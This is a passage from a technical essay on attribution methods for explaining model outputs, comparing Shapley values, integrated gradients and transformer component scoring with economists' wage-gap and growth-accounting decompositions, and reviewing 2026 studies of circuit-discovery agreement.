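Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the axioms themselves, especially additivity. They see little meaning in the sum of two games and cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, a rule could give null players 0 and split the total equally among everyone else. Under that rule, $a$ and $b$ in the two-vector example would get 0.4 each, although $a$ never raises the logit.

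Kumar and colleagues accept that such a rule would be useless for a linear model, so additivity is necessary there. They argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for other models. Suppose a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero. The expected product is 0 unless every feature is known, so all the features get equal credit, even if one has a value of 100 and another a value of 1.

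Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity because attribution is "a kind of forced linearization" and should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. This is a good argument for logits, because researchers routinely subtract one token's logit from another's and average the results over prompts. Scores that couldn't be subtracted and averaged in the same way would be hard to use. But the argument doesn't answer the objection about products. Equal credit is defensible if it means that every factor was necessary, but it doesn't show what would happen if one factor changed.

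Kumar and colleagues show that a score can mislead about this even with one variable. Let the output be $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the average output is 0. At $x=1$, the output and the score of $x$ are both 2. This output is the maximum, so any change in $x$ lowers it, even though the positive score might suggest that a higher $x$ would help.

### An impossibility theorem

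Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about this kind of failure in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; *PNAS*, 2024). They asked whether someone who knows only a feature's score can tell apart two ways the output might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising or falling.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function and baseline. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour farther away. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size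 can do this.

The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For these, completeness and linearity force the score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. One can therefore leave the model unchanged near the input and alter it elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. For a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, compare

$$f_1(x)=2x, \qquad f_2(x)=\begin{cases}6x & \text{if } x\le \tfrac12\\ 4-2x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

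Both functions go from 0 to 2, so every complete method gives $x$ a score of 2. But a slight increase in $x$ raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which function produced it.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the score to choose between two hypotheses. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

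$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the score and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

These are worst-case probabilities, so a score could still be informative about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In a family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well different methods could be used to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images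 every method was close to chance. The image results may depend on treating single pixels as features.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That isn't what it shows, since Shapley values and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity. Nor does the theorem cover every question about a model:

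- If the changes are small enough, the plain gradient can tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature, even though it is not a complete method.
- The theorem does not apply when the model is known to be linear, or when the user knows something else that narrows down the possible models.
- It concerns changes near the actual value and not replacement by the baseline. In the example above, the score of 2 correctly predicts what happens if $x$ goes back to 0.
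- Researchers can run the model on changed inputs. Suppose ten features may each change by 5%, and the output never changes faster than the features. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

The theorem's counterexamples need only two linear pieces outside the range of interest, which makes it more surprising than *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests. *Sum-of-Parts* argues that the theorem is unsurprising because a linear summary obviously can't capture a very complicated model, and it presents a separate impossibility result for simple functions with correlated features. Its more useful contribution is a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features instead of single ones.

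Whether the theorem is relevant to transformer components depends on whether the effect is direct or total. With a frozen scale, the final readout is linear in the component outputs, so a direct score predicts how the frozen logit responds. Total effects pass through later attention and MLP blocks, where the response to a component can be nonlinear, as in $f_2$. A researcher can test whether strengthening a head would raise the logit by strengthening the head and running the model.

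### Applying the axioms to components

Implementation invariance has no direct counterpart for components, because the components are the implementation. If two models give identical answers through different circuits, useful component scores should differ between them. However, some differences in implementation only change how the same mechanism is stored. For example, moving a head's constant output into the attention block's bias changes the head's score if the baseline is zero. None of the axioms distinguishes this kind of difference from a difference in mechanism.

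A weaker requirement does carry over. Once the list of components is fixed, their scores should depend only on how the model's output varies with the components' outputs, not on how the code arranges the remaining computation. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet this requirement when applied directly to the component outputs. Methods that divide credit layer by layer may violate it, as the two ways of computing $x_1x_2x_3$ show.

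Shapley values depend on the list of components. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which two providers of training data are both necessary and get 1/2 each. If one registers under two names and the mechanism needs both parts, there are three necessary players, and each gets 1/3. The provider with two names then gets 2/3 in total, and the other's share falls to 1/3 although it did nothing differently. This violates no axiom, because symmetry requires equal shares in the new game.

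The same thing can happen when researchers choose how finely to divide a transformer. Suppose a logit appears only when an MLP block and all 12 heads of an attention block are on. The MLP block gets 1/2 if the attention block counts as one player and 1/13 if each head counts separately. Real components are rarely all necessary, but even in the two-vector example, splitting $b$ in half changed the score of $a$ from −0.1 to −0.215. Copies cause a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues consider features $A$ and $B$, then add an exact copy of $B$. Before the copy is added, the Shapley value of $A$ gives equal weight to its effect alone and its effect when $B$ is known. With the copy, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3.

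Integrated gradients avoids the splitting problem, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention that economists have characterised the corresponding cost-sharing method through rules about merging and splitting participants. This is an advantage when there is no natural unit. But integrated gradients also gave $a$ a score of −2.03 with a zero baseline, so choosing it for its behaviour under splitting makes the choice of baseline more important.

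With a frozen scale, the null-player axiom requires a score of 0 for $a$, because $a$ writes nothing towards the logit. With a live scale, $a$ lowers the logit, so it is not a null player unless its output never varies and the baseline is its average output.

With a live scale and a zero baseline, a component that writes anything at all will almost never be a null player. Suppose its output $c$ does not point towards the logit direction, and let $q$ be the sum of the other components that are on. Unless the logit happens to be zero, $c$ has no effect only if it leaves the stream's length unchanged, which requires

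$$2\,q\cdot c=-|c|^2 .$$

If this holds for two separate groups of components with sums $q_1$ and $q_2$, then the left side for the two groups combined is $-2|c|^2$, and the condition fails. The axiom therefore excludes very few ways of scoring real components. Direct logit attribution fails sensitivity (a) if it is meant to explain the live logit, because switching on $a$ after $b$ changes that logit but $a$ still scores 0.

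Symmetry is also a weak constraint. The final readout adds the component outputs, so swapping two of them never changes the result. The axiom then requires equal scores only for components that write the same vector and have the same baseline. Two trained heads almost never meet both conditions, so Lerma and Lucas's loophole, which requires variables with different values, applies to almost every pair.

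### Interaction scores and their cost

One way to avoid dividing joint effects is to report them separately. The weights in the sum of unanimity games do exactly this. Baniecki and colleagues call them the Möbius transform and give the formula

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

In the two-vector example, this gives the 1 for $b$ and the −0.2 for the pair.

The full set has $2^n$ weights for $n$ components, far too many to compute or read. Researchers usually stop at pairs, since triples would add 620,620 entries to the 12,090 pairs in GPT-2 small. But stopping early brings back the problem of division, because interactions among larger groups must then be divided among smaller ones. If three components are all necessary for an output of 1, no pair has any effect alone, but the Shapley–Taylor index, a common pairwise measure, gives each of the three pairs 1/3.

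Other pairwise methods mix interactions with individual effects. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. For $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, it gives $x_2$ an individual effect equal to 4/9 of the interaction term, although $x_2$ does nothing without $x_1$. Baniecki and colleagues' method avoids this by keeping one feature switched on while it measures how the others change that feature's score. It needs a separate Shapley calculation for every feature, and the result still depends on the underlying attribution method.

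Interaction scores depend on the game as much as single scores do. The −0.2 disappears if the scale is frozen or if the baseline for $a$ is its average. Even the full set of weights records only what happens when components are fully on or fully off. For both $f_1$ and $f_2$, it contains the same single number, 2.

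## The same disputes in economics: wage gaps, omitted categories and growth accounting

Economists had been splitting totals into contributions for decades before anyone did so with transformers, and they ran into the same difficulties. They want to know, for example, how much of the pay gap between men and women comes from differences in schooling, or how much of a country's growth comes from new machinery. Wages and years of schooling are easier to picture than vectors, so it is easier to see how each choice about splitting the total affects the result.

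### Characteristics and returns

Economists usually analyse pay gaps with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, versions of which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, count the two papers among the most heavily cited in labour economics.

The method starts with a separate linear regression for each group. Each regression estimates what a characteristic is worth in pay, such as how much pay rises with an extra year of schooling. Economists call this amount the return on the characteristic. Write $\bar X_k$ for a group's average of characteristic $k$, $\beta_k$ for its return and $\beta_0$ for the intercept. The gap in average pay between men ($M$) and women ($W$) is then

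$$\bar Y_M-\bar Y_W=\underbrace{\sum_k(\bar X_{Mk}-\bar X_{Wk})\,\beta_{Mk}}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{(\beta_{M0}-\beta_{W0})+\sum_k\bar X_{Wk}\,(\beta_{Mk}-\beta_{Wk})}_{\text{unexplained}} .$$

The explained part is the gap that would remain if everyone earned men's returns and only the characteristics differed. The unexplained part comes from differences in returns and intercepts. Economists often read it as a measure of discrimination, but it also contains the effect of everything the regression leaves out (Jann, 2008, *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*).

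Suppose men average 14 years of schooling with a return of 3 per year, women average 12 years with a return of 2, and both intercepts are zero. Average pay is 42 for men and 24 for women, a gap of 18. At men's returns, the two extra years of schooling explain $2\times3=6$ of the gap, and the difference in returns accounts for the other 12. The formula works equally well with women's returns, in which case the extra years explain only $2\times2=4$ and the difference in returns accounts for 14.

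Oaxaca called this an index number problem. The term comes from price statistics, where the rise in the cost of living depends on whether one prices the old year's shopping basket or the new year's. In the wage example, pay is years times return, so this is the $xy$ example again, with a move from $(12,2)$ to $(14,3)$. The two answers differ by the interaction, $2\times1=2$, which arises only because both the years and the return increase.

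| Method | Characteristics | Returns | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's returns | 6 | 12 | – |
| Women's returns | 4 | 14 | – |
| Average of the two returns | 5 | 13 | – |
| Threefold, starting from women | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Threefold, starting from men | 6 | 14 | −2 |

The threefold versions report the interaction separately. Its sign depends on the starting point, because subtracting both separate effects from men's pay removes the interaction twice. Using the average return splits the interaction equally between the two effects, which here gives the Shapley values.

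Both remedies are older than the Oaxaca–Blinder method. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, describe a 1955 paper in which the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa compared rates, such as death rates, between two populations. She split the difference into a part due to the populations' make-up and a part due to the rates within each category, using the average of the two populations as the reference. She also gave a three-part version with an interaction term. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that her method is a special case of Oaxaca–Blinder, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics.

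### How much the reference group matters

The choice of returns often changes the result moderately. In a worked example from *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* (Giesecke and Jann, 2024), men's average log wage is 0.205 higher than women's, which corresponds to about 23% more pay. Schooling and work experience explain 44% of this gap (0.090) at men's returns and 36% (0.074) at women's.

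Fitting a single regression to everybody and using its returns for both groups avoids the choice, but it can overstate the explained part of the gap. In the same data, the explained part is then 0.095, larger than with either group's own returns. As Jann explained in 2008, if men have more experience on average and also earn more for other reasons, a regression that ignores sex attributes some of that other advantage to experience. In effect, Jann writes, "the difference in wages between men and women is explained by sex". Adding an indicator for sex to the joint regression fixes this and reduces the explained part to 0.082.

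The choice of reference matters more in the American survey data that Fortin and colleagues use. The wage gap in 2000 was 0.233 log points. With men's returns as the reference, 0.036 of it was unexplained, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a joint regression that includes sex, 0.092 was unexplained, which is clearly different from zero. A researcher could therefore report that either 15% or 39% of the gap is unexplained, depending on the reference, and might conclude from the first result that the whole gap has been explained.

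In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where changing the reference group reverses the sign of a contribution. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. With linear regression, the explained or the unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets. Reversals were more common with more flexible models, occurring in 62 subsets with a small neural network and 76 with TabPFN, a transformer trained to make predictions from tables of data. Many of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

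Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference, but −0.7 points with men as the reference, as if men had arrived in slightly better condition. Neither the −0.7-point figure nor the total gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data do not firmly show that men arrived in better condition. But a doctor who saw only the 2.1-point figure would have looked for what made the men sicker.

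Quintero and colleagues also prove that such reversals do not depend on small samples. After they rescale the characteristics, the explained part changes sign for half of all possible combinations of returns. The proportion is one half because they treat the two groups' returns as unrelated, which makes the groups' totals equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. Real returns are related, since a condition that endangers men rarely protects women. In the linear regressions, the explained part changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

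Economists disagree about whether the choice of reference is a defect. Fortin and colleagues see it as choosing a meaningful counterfactual. Using men's returns estimates what women would earn if employers paid them like men, and using women's returns estimates what men would earn if employers paid them like women. Quintero and colleagues reply that in the hospital case, neither direction seems more natural and it isn't clear that the two address different policy questions. Both positions seem right for their own examples. Someone with a particular change in mind can easily defend a reference, but someone who only wants to know how much the patients' condition matters will find it hard to justify one.

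### Moving the zero point

Once the returns are chosen, the explained part of the wage gap divides neatly among characteristics. The division of the unexplained part also depends on where each characteristic's zero is set, because this part multiplies each difference in returns by the level of the characteristic.

In the wage example, an analyst might count schooling from year 10 instead of year 0, on the grounds that nearly everyone has at least that much. Men then have 4 years and women 2. The returns are still 3 and 2, and the intercepts become average pay at year 10, which is 30 for men and 20 for women. At men's returns:

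| Schooling counted from | Explained | Returns on schooling | Intercept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Year 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 18 |

The data and the regressions' predictions are the same in both rows. Yet the first suggests that women lose out because employers reward their schooling less, and the second that they mostly start from lower pay. Jann gives the general formula. Adding a constant $a$ to a characteristic turns the unexplained part into

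$$\big[(\beta_{M0}-a\beta_{M1})-(\beta_{W0}-a\beta_{W1})\big]+(\beta_{M1}-\beta_{W1})(\bar X_W+a),$$

so an amount $a(\beta_{M1}-\beta_{W1})$ moves from the intercept to the returns. Here $a=-10$, and 10 moves the other way. The explained part is safe because it depends on the difference between two levels, from which the constant cancels.

Jann concludes that the detailed split of the unexplained part is meaningful only for characteristics with a natural zero. Schooling arguably has one, but that only weakly justifies the split if nobody in the sample has zero years of schooling, because the intercept then describes people who are not in the data.

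Characteristics such as industry or occupation have no zero. A regression handles them by omitting one category and measuring the others against it, and the choice of omitted category affects the split, as the choice of starting year does. The sociologist F. L. Jones raised this problem in 1983 and called the resulting split "in most applications arbitrary and uninterpretable". Oaxaca and Michael Ransom returned to the problem in 1999.

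Fortin and colleagues show how much the choice of omitted category matters in their American data, using four broad industries. When they omit the sector that includes construction and transport, differences in the returns to industry contribute −0.092 to the unexplained gap, and the intercept contributes 0.128. When they omit education, health and public administration, the figures are +0.014 and 0.022. Both pairs add up to 0.036. The choice of omitted sector, which many readers of a results table would overlook, therefore determines whether differences in industry pay seem to narrow or widen the gap.

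The contributions assigned to individual categories are unreliable even in the explained part. About 24% of the men and 12% of the women worked in manufacturing, and this difference seems to explain nearly three times as much of the wage gap when the second sector is omitted as when the first is. The total for all industries is 0.017 in both cases.

Javier Gardeazabal and Arantza Ugidos proposed a remedy in 2004, as did Myeong-Su Yun in 2005. They require the coefficients of all the categories to add up to zero, so that each one measures a deviation from the average category. Jann notes that the result equals the average over every possible choice of omitted category.

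Suppose men earn 1 more than women in sector A, 2 more in sector B and 6 more in sector C. Half of the women work in A, and a quarter work in each of B and C. If we value differences in sector at men's returns, the unexplained gap is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot6=2.5$.

| Rule | Intercept | Returns to sector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Omit B | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
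| Omit C | 6 | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| Yun's average | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Yun's average, with C listed as two sectors | 3.75 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

Yun's rule gives one answer instead of three, but the last row shows that this answer depends on how finely the statistical office divides the sectors, much as a Shapley value depends on how finely a researcher divides a model. Weighting the categories by how many people work in them would avoid this, but the zero point would then differ from sample to sample.

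Fortin and colleagues object that although such normalisations remove the dependence on an omitted category, the results lose their simple meaning and studies become hard to compare. Yun conceded in 2008 that "some degree of arbitrariness in deriving a normalized equation is unavoidable". For education, Fortin and colleagues see merit in the usual practice of omitting high-school graduates, because readers can then compare results across studies that define this category similarly. Another option is to report the gaps within each sector, which are 1, 2 and 6 in the example. These numbers don't depend on any omitted category, but they don't add up to the total.

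### The order in which factors enter

Many studies add characteristics one at a time and credit each with the resulting fall in the wage gap. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, shows that whenever the characteristics are correlated, this credit depends on the order in which they are added. A single Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition that includes every characteristic does not depend on order.

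Suppose two groups differ by 10 in average pay, and also differ in schooling and test scores. Controlling for schooling alone reduces the pay gap to 4, controlling for test scores alone reduces it to 3, and controlling for both reduces it to 2. Schooling gets credit for 6 of the gap if we control for it first, but only 1 if we control for it after test scores, because people with more schooling also tend to score higher.

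Gelbach's alternative fits only the regression with everything in it and the one with nothing added. The formula for omitted-variable bias, a standard result about regressions, gives the fall in the gap as

$$\text{raw gap}-\text{remaining gap}=\sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k ,$$

where $\Gamma_k$ is the difference between the groups in characteristic $k$ and $\beta_k$ its coefficient in the full regression. If that regression values a year of schooling at 1.5 and a test point at 1, schooling gets $2\times1.5=3$ and test scores get $5\times1=5$.

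| Method | Schooling | Test scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling first | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Test scores first | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Gelbach | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The last two rows give different divisions even though neither depends on order, so requiring independence from order does not determine a unique division. The Shapley row uses regressions that omit a relevant characteristic, and Fortin and colleagues regard the coefficients of such regressions as biased. Gelbach's row is easier to interpret if the full regression is correct.

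In some cases, one order is correct. If an extra year of schooling *causes* higher test scores, then equalising schooling would close 6 of the gap, the figure obtained by putting schooling first. Gelbach's 3 is the direct effect, with test scores held fixed. If ability, as measured by the test, instead causes people to stay in school longer, test scores should come first. Fortin and colleagues accept a fixed order for this kind of reason in a study of young people's outcomes, which controlled for sex and race before test scores and education. An arbitrary order is a problem, but when the order follows the direction of cause, averaging over orders would discard that causal information.

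Order matters more when the outcome isn't linear. Fortin and colleagues give the example of unions and wage inequality. If unions have their largest effect in manufacturing, the decline of unions between 1980 and 2000 appears to have mattered more when calculated with the 1980 mix of industries than with the 2000 mix, which had less manufacturing. One of their methods measures every factor as if it came last. This removes the dependence on order, but the contributions no longer add up to the total.

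Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, which had circulated since 1999, builds a general decomposition method on the Shapley value. It works even for inequality measures that are not sums, such as the Gini coefficient. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, think economists use the method too little and recommend it for large simulation models of the economy, where almost every factor interacts with others. For the function $\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+\beta_3X_2X_3$, the method gives $X_3$ half of the last term, although $X_3$ has no effect without $X_2$. No factor receives the constant $\beta_0$, because it belongs to the reference case in which every factor is absent.

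Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that the average means much. Quintero and colleagues object that it can hide effects with opposite signs. In their heart-rate example, effects of 2.1 and −0.7 points average to 0.7. The method also requires a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with every factor, so Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping factors. But grouping can change the answer, as it does when a researcher scores an attention block as one player instead of 12 heads.

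There is also little sign that different rules converge in practice. Morduch and Sicular (2002) applied several to income inequality in rural Shandong, China, and got sharply different results. They also remarked that the literature contained many applications of such methods but little discussion of how to interpret them.

### Growth accounting and the Divisia index

In growth accounting, the order becomes a continuous path. Robert Solow's 1957 study of American growth is the classic example. Suppose a country's output is $Y=A\,F(K,L)$, where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is productivity, which nobody can measure directly. If each input earns what it adds to output at the margin, its share of national income, $s_K$ or $s_L$, equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. One can therefore weight the growth of each input by its income share and add up over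 time:

$$\ln\frac{Q_T}{Q_0}=\int_0^T\left(s_K\frac{d\ln K}{dt}+s_L\frac{d\ln L}{dt}\right)dt .$$

Any growth in output that $Q$, the Divisia index of inputs, does not account for is treated as growth in productivity. The contributions of capital, labour and productivity therefore add up to total growth even if the assumptions fail. Error nodes similarly make an attribution graph add up, however poor the transcoder is.

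The Divisia index resembles integrated gradients, since both add up slopes along a path. Its path is the country's actual history, which is an advantage over the straight line of integrated gradients, which usually passes through states the model never reaches. But its slopes come from observed income shares, which may not be the slopes of any function. In that case even the total depends on the path. Suppose the capital stock doubles while capital's share is 0.4, then halves again while its share is 0.3, and labour never changes. The index ends $2^{0.1}$ times as high as it began, a rise of about 7%, although the country has the same inputs as at the start. If output is also back where it was, measured productivity will have fallen by almost 7% although actual productivity is unchanged.

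Charles Hulten worked out in 1973 when this cannot happen. Some function $F$ must combine the inputs into a single aggregate, $F$ must have constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles the result), and each input's price must be proportional to the slope of $F$ with respect to that input. The integrand is then the change in $\ln F$, so the integral depends only on the end points.

Hulten's conditions make the total independent of the path, but not its division between capital and labour. Capital's contribution, $\int s_K\,d\ln K$, is independent of the path only if $s_K$ does not vary with $L$. With constant returns, $s_K$ depends only on the ratio $K/L$, so it must be constant. The production function must then be Cobb–Douglas, $F=K^sL^{1-s}$ up to a constant factor. Its logarithm is a sum of one term for capital and one for labour, which is the same condition that Kavak and Wachinger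 state for path-based attribution. Integrated gradients always differentiates a known function, so its total never depends on the path, but the division among inputs does in nearly every real model.

### Whether the parts are causes

Even after an economist has chosen the reference, the zero point and the order, the parts of a decomposition may not be causes. Fortin and colleagues say that decompositions quantify contributions "in an accounting sense" and may not deepen understanding of the mechanisms. They give an example from the economist H. Gregg Lewis, in which an estimate of unions' effect on wages might use non-union wages as a guide to what union members would earn if unions did not exist. This assumes that non-union wages would stay the same without unions, when they would probably change too.

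They also show when the overall split has a causal interpretation. If the two groups are union members and other workers, and the other workers' returns serve as the reference, the unexplained part estimates the effect of unions on their members' pay. This requires that members and non-members with the same observed characteristics do not differ systematically in unobserved ones. Ability can influence schooling without biasing the estimate, as long as the relationship between ability and schooling is the same in both groups. The detailed split among characteristics needs stronger assumptions, so it is less reliable than the overall split.

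For pay gaps between men and women, Fortin and colleagues think the conditions are unlikely to hold. Sex can't be assigned as a treatment, and it influences many of the characteristics in the regression. If women avoid an occupation because they expect discrimination there, the decomposition counts the resulting loss of pay as explained.

Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, develop this objection using mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a cause through some intermediate variable from its effect by other routes. Let $Y(g,x)$ be the pay of someone of sex $g$ with characteristics $x$, and $X(g)$ the characteristics the person would have had as sex $g$, with 1 for men and 0 for women. The total effect is

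$$\underbrace{E[Y(1,X(1))]-E[Y(1,X(0))]}_{\text{through characteristics}}+\underbrace{E[Y(1,X(0))]-E[Y(0,X(0))]}_{\text{by other routes}} .$$

In the wage example this is $(42-36)+(36-24)$, the same 6 and 12 as before. The 36 is the pay of someone whom employers treat as a man but who has a woman's schooling. Nobody can observe such a person, so the number has to come from assumptions. The Oaxaca–Blinder method gives the right answer if pay is linear in the characteristics and nothing outside the model influences any two of sex, characteristics and pay, but family background probably influences both schooling and pay. Also, only people with jobs have wages, and men and women may differ in who takes a job.

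Huber and Solovyeva estimated the gap in wages for the year 2000 in an American survey with five methods that handle these problems differently. The sizes of the explained and unexplained parts generally varied between methods. Controlling for circumstances at birth made little difference, though they acknowledge that they controlled for only a few. Correcting for who works, based on observed characteristics, increased both the total gap and the unexplained part. They could explain less of the gap when they used only people's current situation and left out their work histories, as many studies do. They advise caution in basing policy on such results. The methods disagree because their assumptions differ, and researchers cannot tell from the data which set of assumptions is right.

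### How far the comparison with transformers goes

Freezing the LayerNorm scale is very close to holding returns at one group's values. A logit is an amount, $w\cdot r$, multiplied by a rate, $1/S$, just as pay is schooling multiplied by a return. Removing a component can change both. In the two-vector example, removing $b$ takes the amount from 4 to 0 and the rate from 1/5 to 1/3, and the logit falls by 0.8. One can value the lost amount at either rate:

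| Rate used | Due to the amount | Due to the rate | Contribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, 1/5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Run without $b$, 1/3 | 1.33 | −0.53 | 0.8 |

Direct logit attribution uses the original rate and reports only the part due to the amount. Rushing and Nanda's formula for an ablation uses the rate after the ablation, because it multiplies the change in the frozen score by $S/S'$. Both choices are valid. For $a$, the part due to the amount is 0 and the part due to the rate is −0.2 in both rows. Economists report the unexplained part, which here is the part due to the rate, next to the explained one. A list of frozen scores omits it, so a reader can't see that removing $a$ would have any effect.

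The omitted category in a wage decomposition resembles the baseline used to score a head. Moving a head's constant output into the attention block's bias changes the head's score against a baseline of zero, just as counting schooling from year 10 changes the credit given to returns to schooling. In both cases, a constant moves into an intercept and every prediction stays the same. This does not affect comparisons between two prompts or the explained part of a wage gap, because the constant cancels. Order plays the same role in both fields, but a transformer's layers have a known direction of influence, whereas economists often have to argue about whether schooling or ability comes first.

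Economists and transformer researchers differ in the evidence they can get. A transformer researcher can set a head's output to any value, run the model again and read off the logit, so the counterpart of the unobservable 36 takes one forward pass. Wage studies have to estimate such quantities from people who differ in ways no survey records. In a transformer, there is also no sampling error for a given prompt and intervention, and the list of components can be complete. Most of Huber and Solovyeva's concerns therefore don't apply to transformers, at least when a researcher intervenes directly instead of approximating the effect.

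But exact interventions do not remove the other choices. In the wage example, all the numbers are known without error, and the explained part is still 6 or 4. Quintero and colleagues' theorem likewise assumes unlimited data. When two attribution methods disagree about a transformer, measuring effects more accurately will help only if one of the methods is a poor approximation. Both may already be exact and disagree because they compare the component with different things.

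Economists are more careful in one respect, because some of their methods require that every woman in the comparison has a man with similar characteristics. Huber and Solovyeva drop people without an adequate match. A transformer returns a logit for any combination of component outputs, including combinations that no text would produce, and the logit doesn't show that the combination is unusual.

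### What economists report

Economists have not found a neutral decomposition, but a number of studies report results for both reference groups, and Quintero and colleagues now recommend this for every study. The threefold decomposition provides the same information, because adding its interaction term to either of the other two terms recovers one of the two results. The equivalent for attribution would be to report a component's score with the scale frozen alongside its effect when the scale is allowed to change.

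Jann noted in 2008 that most studies still published only point estimates, and wrote a command for the statistics program Stata that calculates a standard error for each part of the decomposition. The command also offers Yun's normalisation. In a transformer, credit averaged over a sample of prompts needs a standard error too, though credit from a single forward pass does not.

When the order of a decomposition affects the result, Audoly and colleagues praise a study that uses one order in its main text and then checks several others. Fortin and colleagues suggest checking whether a linear regression fits well enough by reweighting one group to match the other's characteristics and seeing how much the answer changes.

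Some studies don't follow these habits. Quintero and colleagues list eight from 2016 to 2025 that report results for only one reference group and give no reason for omitting the other.

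## Whether attribution methods agree, and whether their scores predict interventions

The practical importance of the choices of scale, baseline and path depends on whether methods that choose differently still pick out the same components, and whether a component's score predicts the effect of changing that component. Several studies from 2026 measured one or both in models with billions of parameters.

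### Two methods on the same prompts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two gradient-based methods, RelP and Hanna and colleagues' path method (EAP-IG), on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. For each task, they scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples.

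The two methods' scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani compared whole circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, which is more than chance would predict, since two random selections of 10% of the components would overlap by about 0.05. But EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped even more, by 0.56.

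That 0.56 is partly a result of component counts. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and MLP blocks fill nearly all of the 24 places in EAP-IG's top 10%. Any two sets of 24 drawn from 26 share at least 22, so their overlap can't fall below about 0.85 whatever the tasks are. In the Llama and Qwen models, where this constraint is much weaker, different tasks still shared 45–49% of their combined components. The comparison therefore seems to hold without the Gemma models, though by a smaller margin.

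Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit was specific to its task by ablating its components (setting them to zero) and measuring accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating another task's circuit. Necessity compares the loss from ablating the circuit with the loss from ablating a random set of other components, as a fraction of the model's original accuracy. They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the units.

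| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap in points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

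With heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. RelP's gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7), while the other three had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. Neurons were far more specific to their task than heads and MLP blocks, but very few recurred from one example to the next.

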